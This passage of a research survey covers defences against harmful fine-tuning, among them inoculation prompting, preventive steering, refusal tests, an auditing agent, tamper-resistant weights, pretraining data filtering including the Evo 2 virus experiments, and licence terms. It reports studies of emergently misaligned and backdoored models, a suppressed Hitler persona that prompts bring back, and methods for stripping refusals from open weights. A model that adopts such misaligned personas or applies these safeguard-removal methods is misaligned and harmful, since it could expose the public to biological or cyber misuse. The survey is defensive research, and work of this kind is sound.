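and the layer's output for those prompts stays the same. But this protects only prompts that resemble the chosen ones. It does nothing directly for harmless questions, which is where emergent misalignment appears. Changes elsewhere in the model can also alter the activations, so that X goes out of date. *ASCENT* (2026) notes that methods of this kind generally fix the protected directions before training, and proposes recalculating them during the run. Freezing the weights most involved in safe behaviour is simpler, but *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026)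 cites an analysis in which freezing did not reliably prevent harmful fine-tuning.

It is hard to say which restriction works best. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the experiments behind two widely cited methods, SafeLoRA and SaLoRA, and found that they differed in the layers trained, the training settings, the harmful questions asked and the models used as judges.

### Steering and inoculation

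Preventive steering can keep a model from acquiring a bad trait by pushing it towards that trait during training. The provider finds the direction e in the model's activations that separates "evil" answers from helpful ones. During training, it adds a multiple of e to the activations h at one layer, giving h + αe. Because the added vector already makes the model lean towards the bad persona, the weights need not move that way to fit the customer's bad answers. The provider stops adding the vector after training.

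Inoculation prompting does much the same thing with a written instruction. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it afterwards. The instruction accounts for the bad answers, so training has less effect on how the model behaves without it. They found significantly less emergent misalignment on several datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, in a 2025 paper with the same main title, report that the method also weakened backdoors and subliminal learning in Tan's experiments. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its own models.

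Kaczér and colleagues compared all these approaches except the weight restrictions. The misalignment figures in the table below are averages over four harmful datasets: code, legal advice, medical advice and security advice. The last two columns show whether the model could still learn something useful.

| Defence | Misaligned answers, 7B model | Misaligned answers, 32B model | Altered arithmetic, hardest level | School maths after reinforcement learning |
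|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 30.3% | 37.7% | 90.7% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 0% | 87.7% |
| Preventive steering, α = 5 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 39.2% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 4.5% | 38.4% | 91.0% |
| Random safe examples, 5% | 2.2% | 5.2% | 38.2% | 91.3% |
| Selected safe examples, 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 38.5% | Not tested |

Preventive steering gave the best protection but ruined reinforcement learning, probably because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, which the added vector spoils. Penalising changes in the model's activations hardly reduced misalignment. The team concluded that mixing in selected examples was the best method overall. That seems right for a provider that wants one default, although a provider could also choose the defence to suit each job.

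These figures should be treated with caution because most of the misalignment scores come from single runs on one family of models. The selected examples also did not remove the narrow fault, since the 7B model still gave harmful answers to 52% of the new medical questions. Kaczér and colleagues count this in the method's favour because the model still learned the customer's task, but a patient who asked that model about a medicine would be no safer.

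*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls inoculation prompting the leading defence against emergent misalignment, a description that fits the results on the 32B model better than those on the 7B model. A newer variant inoculates the model earlier in training, before any training on customers' data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), one model treated this way and then trained on risky advice gave misaligned answers 21% of the time on that subject and 17% on others, compared with 49% and 41% without the treatment. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on that subject and about as well on others.

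### Refusal tests

After training, Microsoft checks a fine-tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it, and OpenAI tests finished models against its thirteen safety categories. These tests send harmful requests to the model, and a second model judges the replies. They are inexpensive to run and catch models that have clearly stopped refusing such requests.

The scores depend heavily on how the provider measures them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four small open-weight models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe requests from four collections. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer every request, including those for dangerous information, with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labeled many of these useless replies unsafe. A customer's model could therefore fail the test even if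 it was too limited to do harm.

Judges can also disagree about coherent answers. When the team scored models trained on everyday instructions, the share of replies that Llama Guard classified as harmful did not track the share that another judge classified as complying with the request. A model can comply by explaining the dangers of what the user wants, so judges may score such a reply differently. Harmful replies also generally became more common in the first one or two passes over the data and less common later, so two customers with the same file could get different verdicts because one stopped training earlier. A provider can reduce these errors by testing coherence and performance on the customer's task as well as refusals.

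Customers have seen safety test results change without explanation. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer retrained GPT-4.1 mini with the same settings on a dataset that had passed before, and the new model failed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again and that the customer might have to wait a day or two before retrying.

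### Comparing the model with its original

A refusal score alone doesn't show what the fine-tuning changed. Complying with 8% of harmful requests is alarming if the original model complied with 1%, and unremarkable if it complied with 9%. Microsoft offers customers a tool for comparing a fine-tuned model's quality and safety with its base model's. A host can always make this comparison because it keeps the original.

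Researchers have tried to automate the search for suspicious differences between models. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares two models' next-token probabilities and sampled answers over a fixed list of tasks, to find any on which the fine-tuned model has learned to produce biased content. It worked on more than 200 models, with few false alarms on clean ones. But it can flag words that the model picked up from legitimate training, and it could miss a bias on a task outside the list.

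Even skilled people can fail to find an unknown fault in a model. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes exercises in which teams tried to find a model's hidden tendency to exploit 52 biases in the grader used to train it. Some teams failed even after tens of hours. The paper also cites a warning that test models with one narrow fault are unrealistically easy to catch, so success on them may not carry over to a real customer's model.

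### An auditing agent

Egler and colleagues built their auditing agent to combine these checks. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, prompt the original and fine-tuned models side by side, have other models summarise the whole dataset, write and execute short programs, and run the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' experiment. It could also adapt those requests to the training data, for instance by adding an instruction that appeared throughout the customer's file.

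Of the eight harmful fine-tunes, two paired harmless examples with an instruction that later unlocked harmful answers, and two taught the model to communicate in encoded text. The other four used a mostly harmless dataset with 1% harmful examples, insecure code, insecure code behind a backdoor, and number sequences from a misaligned teacher model. The five harmless fine-tunes used everyday instructions, rated helpful answers, protein science, Kashmiri text, and insecure code for teaching. Every combination of tools was tested in twenty audits of each fine-tune, for a total of 160 audits of harmful fine-tunes and 100 of harmless ones.

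| What the agent could use | Caught with no false alarms | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 330 requests, unadapted | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, questions and adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent achieved almost nothing by questioning the models without seeing the data, because it didn't know what to ask. After reading the data, it could test the fine-tuned model in situations where the training was likely to matter. Normally, only the host has the data and both models.

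The best detection rate, 56.2%, depends on allowing one false alarm in the 100 harmless audits. With none allowed, the rate was 6.2%, so a slightly different set of harmless models could have produced a much lower result. Combining ten audits seems to steady the scores. With access only to the data and the models, a second agent that reviewed ten reports before deciding caught 49.4% of harmful cases without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for one agent with the same access. The agent with all tools caught all eight kinds of harmful fine-tune at least once, though it did worst on the number sequences.

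In the earlier example of 10,000 jobs, a detection rate of 56.2% would catch five or six of the ten harmful jobs and wrongly flag about 100 harmless ones. A human reviewer would at least get a short list, with written reasons for each score. Egler and colleagues expect determined attackers to develop datasets that confuse or mislead the auditor.

### Situations that the tests omit

A model can pass every test and still behave badly in situations the tests don't cover. Dubiński and colleagues found this problem both after inoculation prompting and after adding harmless data. Inoculated models often behave well when the instruction used in training is absent, so standard tests make the defence look more complete than it is.

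In one experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 on the biographical dataset that can make a model call itself Hitler, and added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that instruction, most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the instruction restored, the inoculated models did so nearly 100% of the time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. Inoculated models trained on insecure code also gave misaligned answers when told to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI", an instruction that had no such effect on the original model.

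More questions of the same kind would not have exposed these faults. For example, the GPT-4o model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when asked to format them as code. If each answer is an independent trial, 100 answers in that format would miss the fault about two times in three, and 800 would miss it about 4% of the time, but any number of tests in other formats could miss it.

Testers therefore need to choose situations that resemble the training data. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that best revive a suppressed behaviour produce activations close to those of the inoculation prompt, and that this closeness predicts revival better than similar wording does. A host that knows the inoculation prompt could use this measure to rank possible test prompts, but a provider would still have to guess at situations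 it had no reason to connect with the training.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Live use covers far more situations than any test. If a fine-tuned model misbehaves in one answer out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 answers would miss the problem 99% of the time, but a product that gives a million answers a month would produce about ten bad ones. A host that monitors the model in use might notice them.

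Microsoft's *default safety policies* describe filters that check the user's prompt and the model's reply for categories such as violence and hate, and block the request if either exceeds a set level. These filters still apply to a fine-tuned model, but they would probably miss insecure code or bad advice about car brakes. A host could look for these by sampling conversations for closer review or acting on users' complaints. Closer review raises the same confidentiality problem as human review of training data, except that the private text belongs to the customer's users.

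When a host finds a serious fault, it can suspend the model at once for everyone. It can also search its records for other models trained on the same file, and retest all its stored fine-tunes whenever researchers discover a new kind of failure. These measures don't affect copies that people have downloaded.

Withdrawing a fine-tuned model can hurt people who did nothing wrong. If a clinic's appointment system depends on the model, suspending it stops the system, even if the suspension is a mistake. For faults that pose no immediate danger, the host could give notice, explain the evidence and offer the original model as a temporary replacement. But if a model is helping people build weapons, the host should be able to suspend it without waiting for an appeal.

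## Published weights that resist retraining, and limits on the data needed to retrain them

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't switch off a faulty fine-tune later, so any lasting safeguard has to be in the weights before release. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a realistic defence increases the amount of fine-tuning and data needed. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives attempts to train it out of the weights. Researchers usually measure it by the number of training steps the safeguard withstands. In each step, the training program reads a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights once, so 100 steps with 16 examples per batch use 1,600 examples.

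A safeguard may be too easy to remove even if the effort and expense deter most people. Once one person has removed it and published the altered model, nobody else has to repeat the work. The safeguard therefore has to hold against the most capable person who wants to remove it, unless model hubs can keep altered copies from spreading.

### Refusal training, unlearning and simulated attacks

Refusal training offers little tamper resistance, as the ten-example attacks showed, because it leaves the harmful knowledge in place. Unlearning tries to remove that knowledge after pretraining. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, scrambles the way a model processes hazardous text. Let h₀(x) be the original model's activations for a text x, and h(x) those of the model in training. In outline, training minimises the sum of two averages:

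- over ordinary texts, ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²
- over hazardous texts, max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x)))

The first average keeps the activations for ordinary texts as they were. The second contains the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training turns the activations for hazardous texts away from their old direction, so the rest of the model can no longer use them as before.

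*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied circuit breaking through low-rank adapters in six layers of a model, which left most of what the model had learned in pretraining untouched. Further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to the hazardous subject quickly made this safeguard ineffective, so someone could also disable it by accident while fine-tuning the model for another purpose.

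The same team tried teaching a model false information about the hazardous subject. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite thousands of scientific documents to include errors, then used them in the last stage of pretraining. The model later learned the true facts slightly more slowly, but its scores on the hazardous subject often rose. The researchers suspect that the false documents had made it familiar enough with biology to guess better.

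Tamper-resistant training, or TAR, prepares a model for attack in advance. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer repeatedly plays the attacker, fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. If A(θ) stands for the weights that result from a simulated attack A on the weights θ, the developer minimises

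L_use(θ) + λ × average over attacks of L_safe(A(θ))

where L_use measures errors on ordinary tasks, L_safe measures how badly the safeguard fails after the attack, and λ sets how much ordinary ability the developer will give up for resistance. The method is expensive because every adjustment requires simulated attacks. If an attack takes 50 steps, one step of this training costs more than 50 ordinary ones.

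TAR did not hold up well when other researchers attacked it. O'Brien and colleagues cite evaluations from 2024 and 2025 in which it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less able on unrelated subjects. They left it out of their own comparison because they considered it too resource-intensive and delicate. An attacker can also choose a learning rate, dataset or type of adapter that the developer never simulated.

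Other defences added after pretraining have a similar record. According to Casper and colleagues, designers often report that these defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best last only several hundred training steps when other teams attack them. At the speed of the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, 500 steps take about 51 minutes on two processors. Claims of tamper resistance deserve little weight until someone other than the designers has tried to break the defence.

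Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of attacks, or starting the defence during pretraining. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies training against stronger simulated attacks, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) studies why defences weaken as an attacker keeps training the model.

A safeguard that resisted retraining would also affect legitimate users. Specialists in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* point out that models without refusals can help with cybersecurity research and let police simulate terrorist attacks. If nobody could remove the refusals, these users would need the developer to provide a separate version without them.

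### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues expected that knowledge a model had never learned would be harder to bring out than knowledge it had learned to suppress. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. One model received unfiltered text. For the others, the team removed biology documents that might be relevant to weapons.

The filters first checked documents against a list of keywords that Llama 3.3 70B had drawn up from 24,453 scientific documents. Any document containing at least two of the keywords counted as suspect. The stricter filter removed all suspect documents, which made up 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a classifier to re-examine the suspect documents from the final stage and removed only about 5% of that stage's documents. The classifier needed less than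 1% of the computing used for pretraining. The filtering also removed many harmless documents, because the team preferred removing too much to missing something.

The team tested for weapons knowledge indirectly, using a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects other than biology.

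The team then attacked the filtered models by training them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Training on Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge.

Running ten thousand steps is unusual in this field but inexpensive. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $136 at an assumed $4 per processor-hour, and used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

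Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When a prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that included the abstract.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the model adds to the text it receives. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model's help. But someone with no training might not know which papers to look for or how to combine them. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search their own field better than laypeople, but know of no test of whether the same is true of large models. If so, a model with no knowledge of a field would be a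 poor research assistant in it, even with a search engine.

The researchers tested small models that had not been trained as chatbots, and relied on multiple-choice questions to measure the results. They also attacked their own defence, and say a different attack might succeed where theirs failed. Casper and O'Brien lead both this experiment and the 2026 survey that assesses it favourably, so a test by another group would be especially useful.

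Filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. A scientific procedure depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so a developer can remove them. A model needs no special facts to be rude or willing to help with a crime. O'Brien and colleagues examined models from another project that had filtered out toxic text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Hacking is difficult to filter out because the knowledge needed to attack a program overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to protect it, so a filter strict enough to make a model bad at hacking might also make it bad at programming.

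### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can also assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and measure how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical experts, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of processor time, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

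The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They compared the results with those of three open-weight models and OpenAI's hosted o3, using a version of o3 that did not refuse questions for biology and the ordinary version for hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

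| Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the others; about equal on average in tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | No better on any test |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | Generally the strongest, often by a small margin | Not compared |

Training for hacking made little difference. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from poor time management or clumsy use of tools. None of the models could complete the exercises in simulated computer networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group found that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High level in either field.

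Wallace's team probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had, because it did not fine-tune the other open-weight models for harm. It may also have underestimated the worst case. The team lists its small training sets and simple tools among the study's limits, and notes that further pretraining on the removed documents might have made the attacker's model more capable.

Comparing a new model only with existing ones can also hide a gradual increase in danger. Suppose each of ten releases scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous skill. Every developer could call its own contribution small, yet the tenth model would score 27 points above the first. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers need to consider absolute danger too. OpenAI's use of a fixed High level helps, though the company set the level, ran most of the tests and decided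 whether to publish.

A worst-case test can also become outdated. It measures what attackers can do with current methods and tools, but the published weights will still be available when those improve. The developer can repeat the test later, but could then only warn people about the result.

The study's result on filtering is less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text it drew from several biology datasets. The study compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been reduced this way. After the team had removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest. One likely reason is that half a dataset is still plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their filter flagged. Casper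 and colleagues caution that developers publish too little about their filters for a precise comparison.

Worst-case testing is useful even if filters and tamper-resistant training improve, because it measures the risk that remains when they fail. It protects the public only if the developer would change its plans after a bad result, for example by pretraining again with a stricter filter, delaying publication or keeping the weights private.

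Publishing a model in stages gives the developer more time to watch for misuse before releasing all the weights, which is irreversible. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements in which selected users test the model first, or in which part of it runs on the user's machine and the rest stays on the developer's server. Splitting a model slows it down, because the two parts have to communicate for every token, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. A developer could also distribute an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, far too few for a modern language model.

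### Filtered genomes and the Evo 2 experiments

If a model has never learned a subject, anyone who wants to teach it that subject has to supply the material, which may cost much more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues report that the biology questions and documents used in their study came from a larger collection that cost its makers over $200,000. They think that assembling good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Restricting access to data could then be a more effective control than making the weights hard to change, provided that the attacker can't download the missing material.

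Evo 2, an open-weight model that reads and writes DNA, was trained on about 9 trillion base pairs, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, out of the training data, so the model performed worse on human viruses.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could restore the ability Evo 2 was missing. They trained one copy of the model on publicly available sequences from viruses that infect humans, and another on sequences from viruses that infect only bacteria. They withheld some details of their method and did not publish their code, to avoid helping anyone repeat the work to cause harm.

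They measured how well each version predicted the DNA of 12 viruses that none of the versions had been trained on. The measure was perplexity, which is 1/p, where p is the geometric average of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next letter. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4 and perfect prediction gives 1. They also tested the models on a task that could be relevant to misuse, which was a prediction about another virus the models hadn't been trained on. Guessing scores 0.5 on this task and perfect performance scores 1.

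| Model | Median perplexity on unseen human viruses | Score on the misuse-related prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 before fine-tuning | 3.83 | No better than guessing |
| Evo 2 trained on viruses of bacteria | 3.73 | No better than guessing |
| Evo 2 trained on human viruses | 3.55 | 0.59 |
| Specialist tool | Not tested | 0.8 |

The recovery was partial. A perplexity of 3.55 is still close to what guessing would give, and it was not statistically distinguishable from the 3.73 of the bacterial comparison. The existing specialist tool remained much better at the misuse-related task. Black and colleagues tested only prediction, not the design of new sequences. They also had to use a version of the model that could process much less DNA at once, so their results may understate what fine-tuning can do.

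Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found faster recovery in some cases. When they fine-tuned Evo 2 on close relatives of a virus they had held back, its predictions for that virus soon became about as good as for ordinary sequences from its original training. With more distant relatives, longer training improved predictions by about a fifth in one family of viruses but made no significant difference in another. They also found that the model's activations already contained some of the relevant information before fine-tuning.

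These results look worse for filtering than those in *Deep Ignorance*, though the teams used different models and tests. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better when it removes a whole scientific field than when it removes a narrow topic. Evo 2 had learned a lot about DNA in general, which may have made a gap in its knowledge of one group of viruses easier to fill. The missing sequences were also public, so whoever fine-tuned the model did not need to spend a large sum creating them.

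GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering of this kind slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them when both the data and the weights are public. It also says language models could help attackers remove safeguards from biological models, which would reduce the expertise they need.

### Tiered access to biological data

All six members of Black's team also contributed to a proposal for controlling the data itself. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4, with tighter restrictions at higher levels. The level depends on how much a type of data is likely to contribute to dangerous abilities in a model trained on it. The proposal also includes rules for newly created data. Bloomfield and colleagues cite support for data controls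 in general from more than 100 researchers at a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on the risks of genetic engineering.

Most biological data would stay open. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast interview with Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, estimates the restricted share at about 1%. Approved researchers could use the most sensitive data in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they can analyse data but not take a copy away. In England, researchers already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, to analyse patients' records.

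Fine-tuning complicates that arrangement, because information can leave the system in a model's weights. Black's fine-tuned model had a median perplexity of 2.16 on the viruses it was trained on and 3.55 on unseen ones, so it had retained a good deal about those particular sequences. Whoever approves access to the data would therefore also have to decide who may have the resulting model. If approved researchers could publish its weights, anyone could benefit from the restricted data without applying for access.

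The proposals do not specify who would approve requests for data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, calls on governments, research funders and other organisations to impose the restrictions and asks governments to reassess them regularly. The American engineering-biology consortium EBRC (2026) recommends federal infrastructure for managed access. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) offers ways to verify users' identities and criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user, but it covers access to models, not data.

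Each possible approver has a weakness. A university knows its staff but benefits when their projects go ahead. A funder can set conditions for the work it pays for, but not for a company's private research. A national agency could apply one rule to every laboratory in the country, but it would need specialists in both virology and security, and a slow decision could hold up urgent work. For the highest levels, a national panel seems the best choice, with universities confirming who the applicants are. It would need deadlines, an appeals process and an emergency procedure. It would have no authority over laboratories abroad, so similar countries would have to agree on which data to restrict.

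The emergency procedure matters because the same data can help people respond to an epidemic. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites the World Health Organization's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and controlling outbreaks, and critics' concern that restrictions would hinder research and international cooperation. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher who finds the case for tiered access compelling still suspects that the restricted levels would have covered much of the early research data on the virus. A delay of even a few days could be harmful if vaccine designers were waiting for the data.

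Supporters also haven't settled how much data to restrict. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), asks whether controls on data linked to human pathogens would be enough or would have to cover broader biological data. Broader controls would affect many more harmless projects, but narrower ones might miss the data that matters, since some experts cited in *Responsible AI in biotechnology* say that biological design often relies on unrelated or widely available data. EBRC adds that records that pose little risk individually can become dangerous when combined. An approver would therefore have to consider the data an applicant already has as well as the data requested. EBRC also says that a central collection without tiered controls would give attackers a single target.

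No access scheme can take back the data that Black and Wei used, or the copies on other people's machines. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu argues that legitimate researchers should have access to hazardous data, but that nobody should post it where downloads are anonymous and untraceable. That is achievable for unpublished results. Yassif likewise recommends focusing on the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years. Early controls could keep important data from attackers if those datasets make models far more capable than today's public data can, but they will mostly delay legitimate research if the public data prove sufficient.

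## Licence terms that forbid certain fine-tunes

A developer that publishes a model's weights can release them under a licence that forbids some kinds of fine-tuning. This takes little effort, but fine-tuning works the same way with or without the licence. A ban works only if people who modify the model choose to obey it or someone can make them, and it is legally unsettled whether anyone can.

### The terms of five licences

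Most popular open-weight models come with few conditions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found permissive licences on 61.4% of 500 leading models. Another 17.8% had custom licences with acceptable-use rules, and 3.4% had Google's Gemma terms, which come with a separate use policy. Restrictions seem to be spreading, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with acceptable-use rules were gaining download share from unrestricted ones.

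Apache 2.0 and MIT, the most common permissive licences, come from ordinary software. Both allow people to modify, share and sell the material for any purpose. Anyone who passes it on must keep the licence and copyright notices, and Apache 2.0 also requires them to state any changes. Someone may therefore remove an Apache-licensed model's refusals and share the result if they meet these conditions.

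Meta writes its own licence for Llama and changes it between versions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that the Llama 3.1 licence includes an acceptable-use policy and applies to anyone who distributes a model derived from Llama. The Llama 3.2 policy also forbids intentionally removing safety measures, so someone who deliberately removes the model's refusals breaches it even if they never ask the altered model for anything harmful.

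Llama 2's licence barred people from using the model or its output to improve any other large language model. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reports that Meta lifted this ban with Llama 3.1 and instead required the names of derivatives to begin with "Llama". TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026) still lists the ban among Llama's terms. Anyone modifying a Llama model therefore has to read the licence for the exact version they are using.

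The Gemma terms that cover Gemma 2 also rely on a use policy, which forbids purposes such as generating pornography and attempts to bypass safety filters. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) quotes a clause that requires anyone who shares Gemma or a derivative to give every recipient a copy of the agreement. Google licenses Gemma's code, but not its weights, under Apache 2.0, so it is easy to assume wrongly that the whole package is permissive.

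Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, give broad permission to modify a model but forbid certain uses. The licence for Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, forbids using it to harass people or to spread false information in order to cause harm. Anyone who shares a derivative must impose the same restrictions on its recipients. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found RAILs on 12.1% of models on Hugging Face. It also describes a tool that lets developers choose from 25 clauses, so two RAILs may forbid different things.

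OpenMDW 1.1, which the Linux Foundation released on 28 May 2026, is a permissive licence written for AI models. Dolan submitted it to the Open Source Initiative for review in August (*For Approval*, 2026). The licence grants permission "to deal in the Model Materials without restriction" and covers copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights. Distributors must keep the agreement and any applicable notices. Users may do what they like with the outputs, including training a rival model. They lose their rights under the licence if they sue somebody for patent or copyright infringement over the materials, unless they were sued first. Nvidia had adopted the licence for 19 models by August.

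| Licence | Forbidden purposes | Removing safeguards | Training rival models | Naming and notice | Terms on later derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 or MIT | None | Allowed | Allowed | Keep notices; Apache also requires a statement of changes | Notices only |
| Llama | Listed in a use policy | Forbidden in the Llama 3.2 policy | Forbidden in Llama 2, allowed since 3.1 | Attribution, and "Llama" at the start of the name | Licence and use policy |
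| Gemma terms (Gemma 2) | Listed in a use policy | Policy forbids getting around safety filters | No general ban | Give recipients the agreement | Agreement and use policy |
| RAIL | Listed in the licence | No specific ban in the common versions | No general ban | Give recipients the licence | Use restrictions |
| OpenMDW 1.1 | None | Allowed | Allowed | Keep the agreement and notices | Agreement and notices, for any portion of the original |

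It is often unclear what counts as a derivative. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* points out that models can have a much broader range of derivatives than software, including models trained on another model's outputs. Low-rank adapters are also a difficult case, because OpenMDW's notice duty applies to people who distribute "any portion" of the original materials, and an adapter file contains only the changes. Its maker could argue that the duty does not apply until somebody merges the adapter into the model.

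### From the right to license to a remedy

Suppose Anna downloads a Llama model from Meta and clicks to accept the licence. She removes the model's refusals and posts the altered version without the licence. Ben downloads her version and uses it to write scam emails. Meta could stop either of them through the courts only if that person had violated one of its legal rights.

Copyright would be the most useful right because it binds even people who have never agreed to anything. If Meta owned a copyright in the weights, Ben would need its permission to copy them, and Meta could attach conditions. But Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist and a law professor, argue that American copyright law probably does not protect weights. Copyright requires a human author, but a training algorithm sets the values of the weights. The US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine generates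 without enough human creative control. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and a court could regard weights as a purely functional procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

A developer might claim copyright in its selection of training data instead. That would be difficult, since developers collect most of their data automatically from other people's work. It would also be risky, because calling the model a copy of its training data would help the authors and publishers suing AI companies.

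The best argument for copyright in weights is that they resemble compiled software, which courts protect even though it is only ones and zeros. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code that a person wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights in any form. A developer could reply that its staff make many creative choices about data and training methods, and a court might accept that as authorship.

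The Linux Foundation, the organisation behind OpenMDW, shares the doubts. Dolan, who runs its legal programmes, told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data" with no copyrightable work in it. If nobody owns the weights, a restrictive licence loses its main means of enforcement, whereas a permissive licence has only given people permission they did not need.

Even a valid copyright might not help Meta against every forbidden use. American courts distinguish conditions on the permission to copy from separate promises about behaviour. Copying that breaks a condition can infringe copyright, but breaking a promise is only a breach of contract. Sending a scam email does not copy the model, so a court might treat a ban on scams as a promise.

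Without copyright, Meta would have to rely on contract law. It would have a reasonable claim against Anna, who clicked to accept the terms, but not against Ben, who agreed to nothing. Henderson and Lemley argue that terms can bind, at most, the people who deal with the company. Clauses that require modifiers to pass on the licence are meant to close this gap by having each modifier bind the next person. But if Anna leaves the licence out, Meta would have a claim only against her.

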